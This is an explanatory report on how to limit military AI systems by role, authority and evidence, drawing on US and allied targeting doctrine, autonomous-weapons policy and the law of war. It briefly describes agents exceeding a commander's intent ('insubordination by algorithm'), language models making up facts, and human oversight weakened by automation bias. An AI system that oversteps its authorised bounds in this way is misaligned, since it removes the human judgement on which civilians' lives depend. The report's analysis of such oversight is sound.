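# Limiting Military AI Systems by Role, Authority and Evidence

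## What it means to limit a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations, schedule repairs and, in some weapons, pick out targets. Limiting such a system means deciding, before anyone uses it, what job it does, what it may do without a person's approval, and what evidence must support its outputs before anyone relies on them.

The Pentagon is building more than 300 projects with AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which covers a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of these projects, which ranged from spotting battlefield targets to processing surveillance.

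Different military AI systems fail in different ways. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that critics and regulators should, wherever they can, name the particular system instead of saying "AI", because an objection to one system often doesn't apply to another. Their examples include a face-recognition service, where bias and false matches are the obvious worry, and a program that summarises intercepted radio speech. People's appearance hardly matters for the radio program, but the program may flag a harmless local expression as suspect.

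### Four kinds of system

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes whole answers by repeating that prediction. A chatbot is a language model that people use through conversation. Predicting the next word does not guarantee that a fluent answer is true. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites an April 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up facts in roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual queries. Newer models may well do better. Kane and Chaudhry argue more broadly that reliability varies enormously by task, so a model's skill at drafting memos is poor evidence that it will get a grid reference right.

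An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a database search or an email account, that can carry out a series of steps by itself. Like a chatbot, it can write a supply plan, but with the right connections it can also look up the stocks and place the order. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, warn that such a system may do something that nobody programmed or foresaw and so exceed the commander's intent. They call this "insubordination by algorithm", a slightly misleading phrase because a program cannot disobey. Their remedy is to have systems work within clearly defined boundaries.

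A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person makes. Wood and colleagues trace such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, write that these systems can point out relevant information, forecast events such as an enemy movement, or recommend an action, for instance by nominating a target. One system may do any or all of these.

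The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so anyone relying on the wording should check which version is in force.

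A person is "in the loop" when the system needs their approval for each action, and "on the loop" when they watch the system and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the first with the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" weapons, which can engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Agents fit these categories badly. Just Security finds it unclear where the Pentagon's directive would put a system that plans and carries out several steps of an operation but is not itself a weapon.

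Blanchard and Bruun also find that errors lead to harm differently in autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. That person is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias), and a system that ranks targets also influences which ones the staff looks at in the first place.

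Most military AI now in use appears to be decision support, though nobody outside the armed forces can give an exact share because governments classify much of the work. One good reason to think it makes up the majority is that it has many more possible uses than autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun divide the targeting cycle, the staff process behind a strike, into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons act only in the third, while decision support can serve all four, although its use in setting goals is still mostly aspirational. Decision support also has uses outside targeting, in supply and maintenance.

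Another reason is that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. Air-defence systems can be autonomous weapons, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that they generally run simple, rule-based software. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

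The balance between human and AI control may shift towards AI. NDTV also reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 and now foresees systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Secretary of War ordered work in September towards a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027.

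### Two designs

Staff officers encounter language models in two forms. A general-purpose assistant is an AI system, usually a chatbot, that accepts any question and has no fixed task. The chatbots on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, are examples. A role-bound system is one that an armed force has approved for a named task, with stated users, inputs, outputs and limits.

Commercial products vary in how narrowly their tasks are defined. Wood and colleagues describe an audio tool from the company Primer which, if its marketing is right, isolates Russian speech in intercepted signals, translates it and summarizes it in bullet points. Those functions come close to defining a role for the tool. They contrast it with MetaConstellation, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radar, ship transponders and social media and lets users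 ask questions in plain English. The platform's subject matter is limited, but users can give it a different task with each question.

The same language model can run inside either design. Kane and Chaudhry recount that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used the commercial model Claude through Maven, Palantir's platform for military data and targeting. A system is role-bound because of its approval and the software that enforces it. Kane and Chaudhry draw a somewhat different line, between narrow AI, which does one task and stays fixed, and generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. Even when a system's role is fixed, the supplier may replace its language model, and the old test results would then describe a model that is no longer running.

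### Three limits

A system's role is the task the armed force has approved it to do and the people it may do it for. A role has to be specific enough that a user can tell when a request falls outside it, as with "Translate intercepted Russian radio traffic for analysts of this brigade." "Help the intelligence staff" is hardly a role, because almost any request fits it.

A system's authority is what it may do without further approval from a person, from answering a question to taking an action. This is separate from what the system can do. The Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from this example that configuration, rules of engagement (the orders on when, where and against whom force may be used) and command can determine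 what kind of system a machine is. Just Security describes a newer case, Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each engagement.

Under the evidence limit, each output must include its sources, their dates and a statement of confidence. The system must also be qualified before fielding, meaning that test results show it performs its role well enough.

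A system can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. A program might cite a dated source for every statement it makes but miss half of the errors it is meant to find, and only a test would reveal the failure. Another program might have excellent test results but give its conclusions without supporting evidence. A reviewer would know that it is usually right but would have no way to tell whether it is right about a particular case.

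Existing rules and arguments tend to address one or the other. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain a weapon's technologies and data sources, which is closer to the first. Kane and Chaudhry address the second when they ask whether the Pentagon can evaluate systems before deploying them. Qualification must also be maintained after fielding, and KJZZ reports that three of the ten officials in the GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects once deployed.

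Annett and Giordano accept that tracing an output to its source is necessary, but they point out that knowing which data most influenced a recommendation does not explain why the action should be taken. A person still has to make that judgement, even when both kinds of evidence are complete and the citations are good.

Each limit can be strict while the others are loose, as three simplified cases show. The evidence column lists what each output must include.

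| System | Role | Authority | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence battery in automatic mode | Tight: engages incoming aircraft and missiles | Loose: fires without approval | Loose: nobody sees sources before it fires |
| Staff chatbot with no connected tools | Loose: takes any question | Tight: can only answer | Loose: sources are optional |
| Research agent with access to staff files | Loose: takes any request | Loose: edits files and sends messages by itself | Tight: gives a dated source for every statement |

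The chatbot can influence a decision about force even though it can only produce text, which makes it look like the safest of the three. An officer can paste that text into a target file with no source attached and no test to support it.

### How a headquarters divides the work

People in a military headquarters already work under limits of this sort. The commander makes the decision and is responsible for the result, while a staff does the preparation. Intelligence officers describe the enemy, operations officers draft courses of action (the plans the commander chooses from), logistics officers work out what the force can supply, and a legal adviser gives an opinion on lawfulness. Each has a defined job, so a logistics officer who suspects that a building is no longer a barracks should tell someone but does not rewrite the intelligence file. Blanchard and Bruun describe the handling of a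 proposed strike as a rarely linear series of interdependent decisions by several people.

### The target-file checker

The target-file checker is an invented system with invented numbers. A target file is the folder that a staff keeps on a proposed target. It records where the target is, what it is, and why the staff considers it military, along with the images and reports that support those claims. In this example, a headquarters produces 200 proposed files a day, and 8 of them rest on outdated information. A unit may have moved out, or a warehouse may have become a clinic, since an analyst last looked. An officer opening files at random would find an average of one bad file in every 25. Mistakes about what stands on a site can kill many people. NDTV mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children.

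The checker's role is to compare each proposed file with recent imagery and databases and report whether the file's evidence is current. Its users are the officers who review files before anyone approves them. It has the authority to flag a file and hold it until a reviewer releases it, but it may not propose a target, alter a file or approve one. Each report must name the images and records it used, give their dates, and state the level of confidence in the result. Before fielding, tests on files with known answers must show how many outdated files the checker catches and how many sound ones it holds by mistake. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because a program that reported every file as current would be right about 192 files in 200, or 96 percent, but would miss all eight outdated files.

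The checker still has some power under these limits. If it wrongly holds a file, it delays a strike that may be urgent. Failing to flag outdated evidence leaves the headquarters no worse off than it was without the checker, unless the reviewer has come to treat unflagged files as safe. "Current" means only that the evidence is up to date, so a current file can still describe a target that it would be unlawful to attack.

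Now suppose an officer gives the same file to a general-purpose assistant and asks, "Is this a valid target?" The officer could be asking whether the information is recent, whether the site is a military objective in law, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, whether the rules of engagement allow this unit to strike it, or whether striking it would serve the commander's plan. In a headquarters, different people answer these questions, and a machine should not settle some of them. The ICRC told the United Nations in 2025 that machines may carry out certain technical tasks, but that the humans who plan, decide upon or execute attacks must determine whether those attacks are lawful. Comparing dates on images is a technical task, but the officer may mistake a "yes" from the assistant for a legal finding.

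The assistant's sources are also unspecified. It might draw on the file itself, on a connected database, or on training text that ends months before the image was taken, and the officer may not learn which unless someone has required it to cite and date its sources. The question also doesn't identify who is asking. An analyst tidying a draft and a commander about to approve a strike would type the same words, although the commander needs far stronger grounds. Nobody has decided how the answer may be used, either. The analyst may take it as a hint to look again, or may copy it into the file, where the next reader will find the target described as valid.

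A careful officer can fix much of this with a longer prompt that names the task, lists the permitted sources and asks for dates. But those limits apply only while that prompt is in use. The next shift may write a different one, and the headquarters has tested neither prompt.

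## Find which decisions US doctrine gives to commanders

In a US headquarters, one person must decide whether a target is valid, and another may decide whether to strike it. The limits on an AI system depend on whose decision it informs, so anyone setting those limits should identify these people first.

Doctrine, the official guidance on how a force fights, usually identifies which decisions belong to commanders. According to its preface, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), is authoritative, but a commander may depart from it in exceptional circumstances. Pentagon directives are policy, and they set requirements the whole department must meet before it builds or fields something.

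The most useful sentences in these documents have a person as their subject and a verb such as "approve", "validate", "nominate" or "advise". An AI system built for a lawyer who advises needs different limits from one built for a commander who approves, even if both sit in the same meeting. Sentences that don't identify who acts are harder to use. The targeting manual recounts a mission in Afghanistan in September 2003, when intelligence staff found a target outside a remote village. An AC-130 gunship identified it and "was cleared to engage it", and the attack killed eight enemy fighters. The account leaves out who gave the clearance, which the designer of an AI system for such a mission would need to know.

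### What a commander can delegate

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) defines command and control as the exercise of authority by "a properly designated commander" over assigned and attached forces. No commander can make every decision personally, so the Army uses an approach called mission command, in which commanders state an operation's purpose and leave subordinates as much freedom as possible in how to achieve it.

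The approach goes back to Prussia, where military reformers responding to a defeat by Napoleon realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. In their method, a commander gave a subordinate a clear goal, the resources to reach it and a time limit, and the subordinate made the plan. American regulations of 1905 applied similar reasoning to written orders, which were to contain everything beyond the subordinate's own authority, "but nothing more".

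Under FM 6-0, an older U.S. Army manual, commanders may delegate authority to subordinates, including staff officers, who can then decide and act in the commander's name within specified areas. Subordinates answer to the commander for their use of that authority, but the commander cannot delegate responsibility and remains responsible for what they do with it.

Delegation in this sense requires both the giver and the receiver of authority to be people. If a colonel lets a major release target files, the major answers to the colonel for each release. A program cannot answer to anybody, so letting one hold files is more accurately described as configuring a tool than as delegating a decision. The colonel should be as ready to explain that configuration as any other order.

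Mission command lets subordinates choose how to reach a goal, but the Army requires them to be competent and to share the commander's understanding and trust. These conditions weaken the case for giving agents the same freedom, even though an agent connected to live data may know more about the situation than headquarters does, as the Prussian field officer did. A commander can get to know a lieutenant over months of exercises, but it is much harder to establish that a language model understands an order the way its author meant it. The Prussian system also relied on officers trained to make their own decisions, who would break an earlier instruction if the situation called for it, and few commanders would want software to do that on its own initiative.

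Mission command affects which headquarters a system should report to. If a brigade commander holds the decision, the system should normally report to the brigade, because a senior commander who gets a detailed view of the battlefield from it may be tempted to take back decisions that subordinates are better placed to make.

### The targeting cycle, phase by phase

The latest public edition of the targeting manual is from 2018. The Pentagon has revised it at least twice since, in September 2024 and April 2026, so some details below may have changed.

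The central figure is the joint force commander, who leads forces from more than one service. Component commanders lead the air, land, maritime and special operations parts of that force. The cycle has six phases, which can overlap and repeat.

Targeting begins with the joint force commander's guidance, which sets priorities among targets, the criteria for identifying them and the actions that units may take against them. The guidance also records whether the commander has delegated the power to validate targets or to approve the prioritised target list. Anyone designing a system for a particular headquarters should ask for this guidance early, because the published manual describes only who usually holds those powers.

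In the second phase, target development, the staff open an electronic folder for each proposed target and add intelligence, planning and legal information. When the folder meets the command's quality standards, the proposed target becomes a candidate target.

The commander may then ask the intelligence agencies to vet candidate targets, particularly those that run a high risk of misidentification or may have both civilian and military uses. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would take analysts away from the riskiest cases. The agencies' replies clarify what is uncertain but do not restrict the commander's authority to strike. The Joint Chiefs add that the replies are not meant "to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". If an AI system took over some of the vetting, a reassuring reply from it would likewise not reduce the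 commander's responsibility.

Next, a board or similar body validates the candidate by checking that it serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the headquarters forbids certain actions against it, such as the use of cluster munitions. The joint force commander is ultimately responsible for these validations. The staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools, which are not targets.

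So "valid" has a specific meaning in the doctrine, which doesn't include permission to attack. Component commanders and others nominate targets from the validated lists, the staff combine the nominations into a draft list in order of priority, and the joint force commander approves the result. If a chatbot answers "yes, this is a valid target", one officer could think that the target has passed the board and another that the commander has approved it.

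In the third phase, planners match weapons and other capabilities to the targets. Trained and certified staff use a repeatable method to estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property. The manual separates this estimate from the decision it supports, and says that nobody may authorise a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". An AI system may therefore help to produce the estimate, but a rule that approved every strike below a certain casualty figure would violate doctrine even if every figure were correct. If the expected harm exceeds set criteria, the decision passes from the headquarters to the Secretary of Defense or the president.

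In the fourth phase, the commander formally approves, rejects or modifies the draft list. (The manual also describes this approval under target development, a sign of how much the phases overlap.) The intelligence agencies should have a chance to raise their concerns again before the decision to engage a target, especially if considerable time has passed since validation. Component commanders then issue orders to the units that will carry out the strikes.

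During the fifth phase, units plan and execute their missions. They check that each planned target still matters to the objectives and that they have located it accurately. They also handle unscheduled targets through a faster process whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The general standards for intelligence stay the same, but the staff may know these targets in less detail. Only the joint force commander may designate a target as time-sensitive, meaning important or dangerous enough to divert forces from other work. For other fast decisions, the joint force commander should state how much risk is acceptable so that commanders on the scene can act within those bounds. The person making the decision may have only minutes and may be far from the staff who built the target's file.

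In the last phase, the staff assess what the strike did and may recommend another. Some effects take weeks or months to appear.

The staff judge advocate, the commander's military lawyer, advises the commander and the staff throughout the process rather than in a separate legal phase. This advice covers the law of war, the rules of engagement and agreements with other countries. The lawyer contributes most at validation, where the target must comply with the law, and when the commander weighs expected civilian harm against the military purpose of the strike. The commander decides whether to strike, so a system that summarises legal issues for the lawyer is two steps away from that decision. It would need tighter limits if its summaries went directly to the commander.

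### What the April 2026 revision adds

The revised manual is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg's reporters read the changes and described them in *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, published in The Straits Times. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, while in future systems AI would initiate actions and humans would monitor them. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

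The published quotations don't make clear which actions "initiates" covers. It could apply to a program that turns a drone's camera towards a suspicious vehicle as well as to one that fires a missile. After the camera turns, people still have several decisions to make before anyone comes to harm. Once the missile is fired, monitoring helps only if the person watching can understand the situation and stop the weapon in time. To apply the new language, a headquarters would have to specify, for each action in the cycle, whether a machine may start it.

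The revision also warns that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them. An appendix on automation adds that commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area, and for compliance with the law of war, whatever tools they use. The written doctrine therefore keeps the old principle of delegation, though practice may differ.

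The new chapter describes a possible future and does not give permission to field such systems now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, whose report NDTV carried, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Still, a Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions significant and said they came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames. The chapter may influence systems well before anyone changes the rules for using them, because staff tend to plan and buy equipment with future doctrine in mind.

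### Directive 3000.09 covers weapons

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its purpose was to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". According to the Federation of American Scientists, the causes of failure that the Pentagon had in mind include human error, software errors, lost communications and enemy cyber attacks.

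A new version took effect in January 2023. Its most important requirement for commanders is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow the people who command and operate them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't specify how much judgment is enough. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition.

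There is a reasonable case for leaving the wording flexible. The crew of an air-defence battery may have seconds to react to a missile, while the planners of a strike on a bridge may have days, so a single standard would be either too lax for the planners or too strict for the crew. The wording also allows for judgement exercised in advance, as when a commander decides where and when to switch a battery to automatic mode. However, this flexibility means that two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the same weapon complies. Campaigners have asked instead for "meaningful human control", which The Straits Times treats as a much stronger safeguard, but "meaningful" would also need a definition before anyone could test for it.

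A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would partly define the standard. According to Liang, it would require weapons to permit human supervision, intervention and manual control, to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. An engineer can check for these features, but their presence doesn't establish whether a person had enough time or knowledge to make a good decision. The bill's passage through the full Congress was also uncertain.

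The directive mainly requires senior officials to review a covered weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office responsible for emerging capabilities, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. SOFREP's *DoD on Killer AI Robots* explains that laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments are exempt from these reviews, and that the Deputy Secretary can waive either or both for urgent military need.

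Systems that defend a crewed base or ship against sudden or massed attack under an operator's supervision are also exempt. This exemption covers much of existing air and missile defence. The 2023 rewrite added a page-long flowchart of go/no-go decisions, which Breaking Defense calls one of its more helpful features. Outsiders have found it hard to see how strict the reviews are in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon was saying little about them nine months after the rewrite.

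Decision-support systems fall outside the directive because they are not weapons. A program could rank every target in a campaign without senior review, as long as people made the decisions and separate weapons carried them out. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system, including the software. This would bring some influential systems under review, but it could also bring in hundreds of minor ones. Requiring two senior reviews for every tool that sorts images would probably make the reviews a formality. Basing the level of review on the decision a system informs seems more practical. A program that recommends targets deserves closer scrutiny than one that corrects place names, even though both contribute to the same kill chain.

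#### The update ordered in June 2026

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, requires the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. According to the Small Wars Journal (2026) summary, the review is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities. Either stricter or looser rules could meet that aim, since a weapon can respect the chain of command while acting with very little supervision.

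Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a quick rewrite of the directive would loosen its requirements. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. He credited the existing directive with procedures that confine weapons to a geographical area and let people terminate their use.

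The 90 days ended on September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on December 2, lists the next steps towards the new command without mentioning a revised directive. This is weak evidence, since the report is about something else and the Pentagon could have changed the directive without announcing it, as it did with the targeting manual. The 2023 text remains the one to cite until a new version appears.

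### Nuclear weapons

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, so it is clear whose decision an AI system might affect. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. A later administration can replace that policy, which is one reason some members of Congress want a rule in statute.

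The Senate committee's draft contains such a rule. Liang reports that the rule would prohibit using autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

The omission matters because the decision to launch depends on other people's work. A program that assesses whether a radar signal is an incoming missile does not launch anything, but a president with a few minutes to decide might have little else to go on. The 2022 policy covers this case better because it extends to actions that inform the decision. But it only requires a human to take part in those actions, so AI can still be used in them, and the human may have no independent way to check the program's assessment.

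### Where the target-file checker fits

The target-file checker belongs in target development, after the staff have built a file and before the validation board considers it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction on target development, *CJCSI 3370.01*, includes a sample checklist and a separate part on vetting and validation, so the checker would add a step to an existing procedure. Some targeting experts want something similar. They told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review.

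Suppose the joint force commander in the example has delegated validation to the director of operations, who chairs the board. The reviewing officers use the checker, but it informs the director's decision about whether the target is valid. A reviewer who releases a held file judges only that the evidence is recent enough for the board to consider. If the target is sensitive enough to go to the Secretary of Defense or the president, the checker's report should go with the file, because that person will rely on the same images.

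The report also needs a date, because evidence that is current at validation may be outdated by the time of the strike. If 1 percent (another invented number) of a day's 192 current files became outdated each day, about 6 would be outdated three days later, even if the checker had made no mistakes.

The obvious remedy is to run the checker again just before the strike, which the headquarters should approve and test as a new role. The second check would serve a different person, the commander on the scene, who might lose the target while a reviewer decided whether to release the file. The table shows the checker with only its original role.

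| Phase | Decision | Who decides in the example | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Guidance | Which targets matter, and who may validate them | Joint force commander | Nothing |
| 2. Target development | Whether a proposed target is valid | Director of operations, by delegation | Flags files with outdated evidence and holds them until a reviewer releases them |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Which weapons or other means suit the target | Component commander, using staff estimates | Nothing |
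| 4. Commander's decision | Whether to approve the prioritised list | Joint force commander | Nothing new; its dated report stays in the file |
| 5. Execution | Whether to strike now | Commander on the scene, within the guidance | Nothing without separate approval |
| 6. Assessment | Whether to strike again | Commander, on the staff's recommendation | Nothing |

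## Check what allied doctrine and the law of war require

A US headquarters often plans strikes with allies, who have their own rules about AI, and the law of war applies to all of them. Under both American and allied rules, people must answer for the use of force, but the rules cover different systems and require approval from different officials.

### Britain's JSP 936

The main British rulebook is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers many more systems than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does. These include software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that draft courses of action, and language models in a personnel office. JSP 936 would also cover the target-file checker, which the American directive doesn't.

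The ministry exempts common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, from its rules "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low". The exemption therefore depends on the task. It covers an officer who asks Copilot to tidy the minutes of a meeting. If the same officer asks Copilot whether a target file looks sound, the answer could contribute to someone's death and the exemption no longer applies, but nobody will have assessed Copilot for that task.

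Every major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. UK Defence Journal reports that each has now done so. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk, even if the system only plans convoys.

A system's ethical risk determines how senior its approver must be. Assessors rate that risk from minor to critical by combining likelihood and impact. Critical risks go to the ministry's Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a top civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments, while moderate and minor ones stay within the organisation.

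The residual risk rating determines who approves a system. It covers the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. Suppose assessors rate the checker "major" because people could die if it misses an outdated file, then lower the rating to "moderate" because they expect human reviewers to catch what it misses. The organisation that wants the checker can then approve it instead of the defence-wide body. If the reviewers trust every unflagged file, that organisation has approved a major risk by itself. Anyone examining such a rating should ask for evidence that the safeguards work.

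JSP 936 also requires limits on a system's behaviour, which may restrict where it operates, when it operates or what it does. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must stop using it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. To gauge how much influence an advisory tool will have, the project team should identify the operator's other sources of information and where they come from. For the checker, the team would ask whether reviewers can open the images themselves or see only the checker's report.

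The rules may be looser in practice than they look. The ministry's covering note calls them an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. A project that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it if it assesses and manages the added risk. The toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, so outsiders know the names of the ratings but not how assessors arrive at them. The rules may also change soon, since techUK's *DefTech and the DIP* lists new frameworks on "Dependable AI" and "Responsible Use of AI" among the ministry's plans.

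For a coalition, the most important British rule may be that the Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that AI developed by another country meets British policy before British forces use it. If an American company built the checker, the Pentagon's approval would be useful evidence, but the British officer would still have to be satisfied before a British unit used the checker.

### Reports that Britain may let AI select targets

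According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, British ministers were re-examining in May 2026 whether humans must always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must always be a human in the loop but that forces must be able to take the human out "when required". He insisted that this was consistent with existing policy.

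He may be right, because the 2022 policy is vague. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets", and a commander who decides where and when to launch a drone is arguably involved even if the drone picks the target. Experts in international law told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment bans removing people from targeting decisions. One of them, Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University, warned that doing so could strain the legal rules on responsibility and the protection of civilians.

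Britain has had a new prime minister since then, but the official wording has not changed. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in late November that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must have human involvement. So the earlier reports are evidence of pressure on the policy, but not of a decision to abandon it.

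The pressure is likely to continue. *The Defence Investment Plan* of June 2026 commits over £5 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. It also gives a leading role on regulation to the ministry's new Uncrewed Systems Centre, which will manage common standards and assurance models for these systems and aims to establish "a regulatory pathway for defence innovation". *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, from the campaign group Drone Wars UK, says a separate taskforce for rapid AI development has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". Those exemptions may not cover JSP 936, but an ally receiving one of the taskforce's systems should ask whether JSP 936 was followed.

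AI can also influence which targets Britain attacks even if weapons policy stays the same. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies to develop decision-support software for Asgard, an army programme meant to find and strike targets faster (Computer Weekly, *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*, 2026). JSP 936 covers such software, so its approval process may matter more here than the argument about keeping a human in the loop.

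### NATO and China

NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, quotes the principle on responsibility, which calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and adds that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The first phrase is about as vague as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". The second is firmer but doesn't specify which human is responsible. A NATO review board has been working on a certification standard, which could add some testable requirements to the principles.

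NATO's joint targeting manual, AJP-3.9, follows much the same six-phase cycle as the American one, but under it more people can reject a strike. Commanders choose targets within political direction from the North Atlantic Council, where member governments decide by consensus. Each country can also keep its own forces out of a particular strike. If the target-file checker served a NATO headquarters, its report should reach the national representatives who make that decision, since they need to know how old the evidence is.

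Some NATO members are debating whether to loosen their limits on autonomous weapons, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). The shared principles would probably not prevent looser limits, because the word "appropriate" can be interpreted to allow them.

China's position is only declaratory, although it sounds stricter than NATO's. Outsiders cannot check how Chinese forces apply it. In 2018 China publicly backed a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have covered very little. For instance, a weapon would count only if nobody could stop it once it had started, and few armed forces would want such a weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls the Chinese criteria technologically and logically implausible. The position is poor evidence of what Chinese systems may do, and it doesn't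 address decision support.

### What the law of war requires

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, imposes three relevant duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to tell civilians from fighters and civilian buildings from military objectives, and forbids them to direct attacks at civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage expected. Precaution requires attackers to take practical steps to check the target and reduce civilian harm.

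Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to be excessive. If it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective, the attack must stop. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* also places the duty to verify on those planning an attack, so the duty applies to staff officers as well as the commander who approves their work.

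More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, China and Russia. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. Both still have the three basic duties under customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as legally binding. The United States disputes some of the protocol's details, but these differences would hardly change the limits on the checker.

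#### Why the duties rest on people

Article 57 places its main duties on people who plan or decide on attacks. A court can try a commander, but not a program, for an unlawful attack. JSP 936 adds the moral argument that humans are "unique moral agents" and so remain responsible for how they use AI.

In 2014 David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could tell civilians from fighters or judge proportionality. He now believes that AI can assess whether a target is legitimate and whether civilians would die, under the supervision of a person who does not have to approve each attack. *Роботи с морал?*, from the Bulgarian outlet Vesti.bg, relays his argument, which rests partly on the speed of modern weapons.

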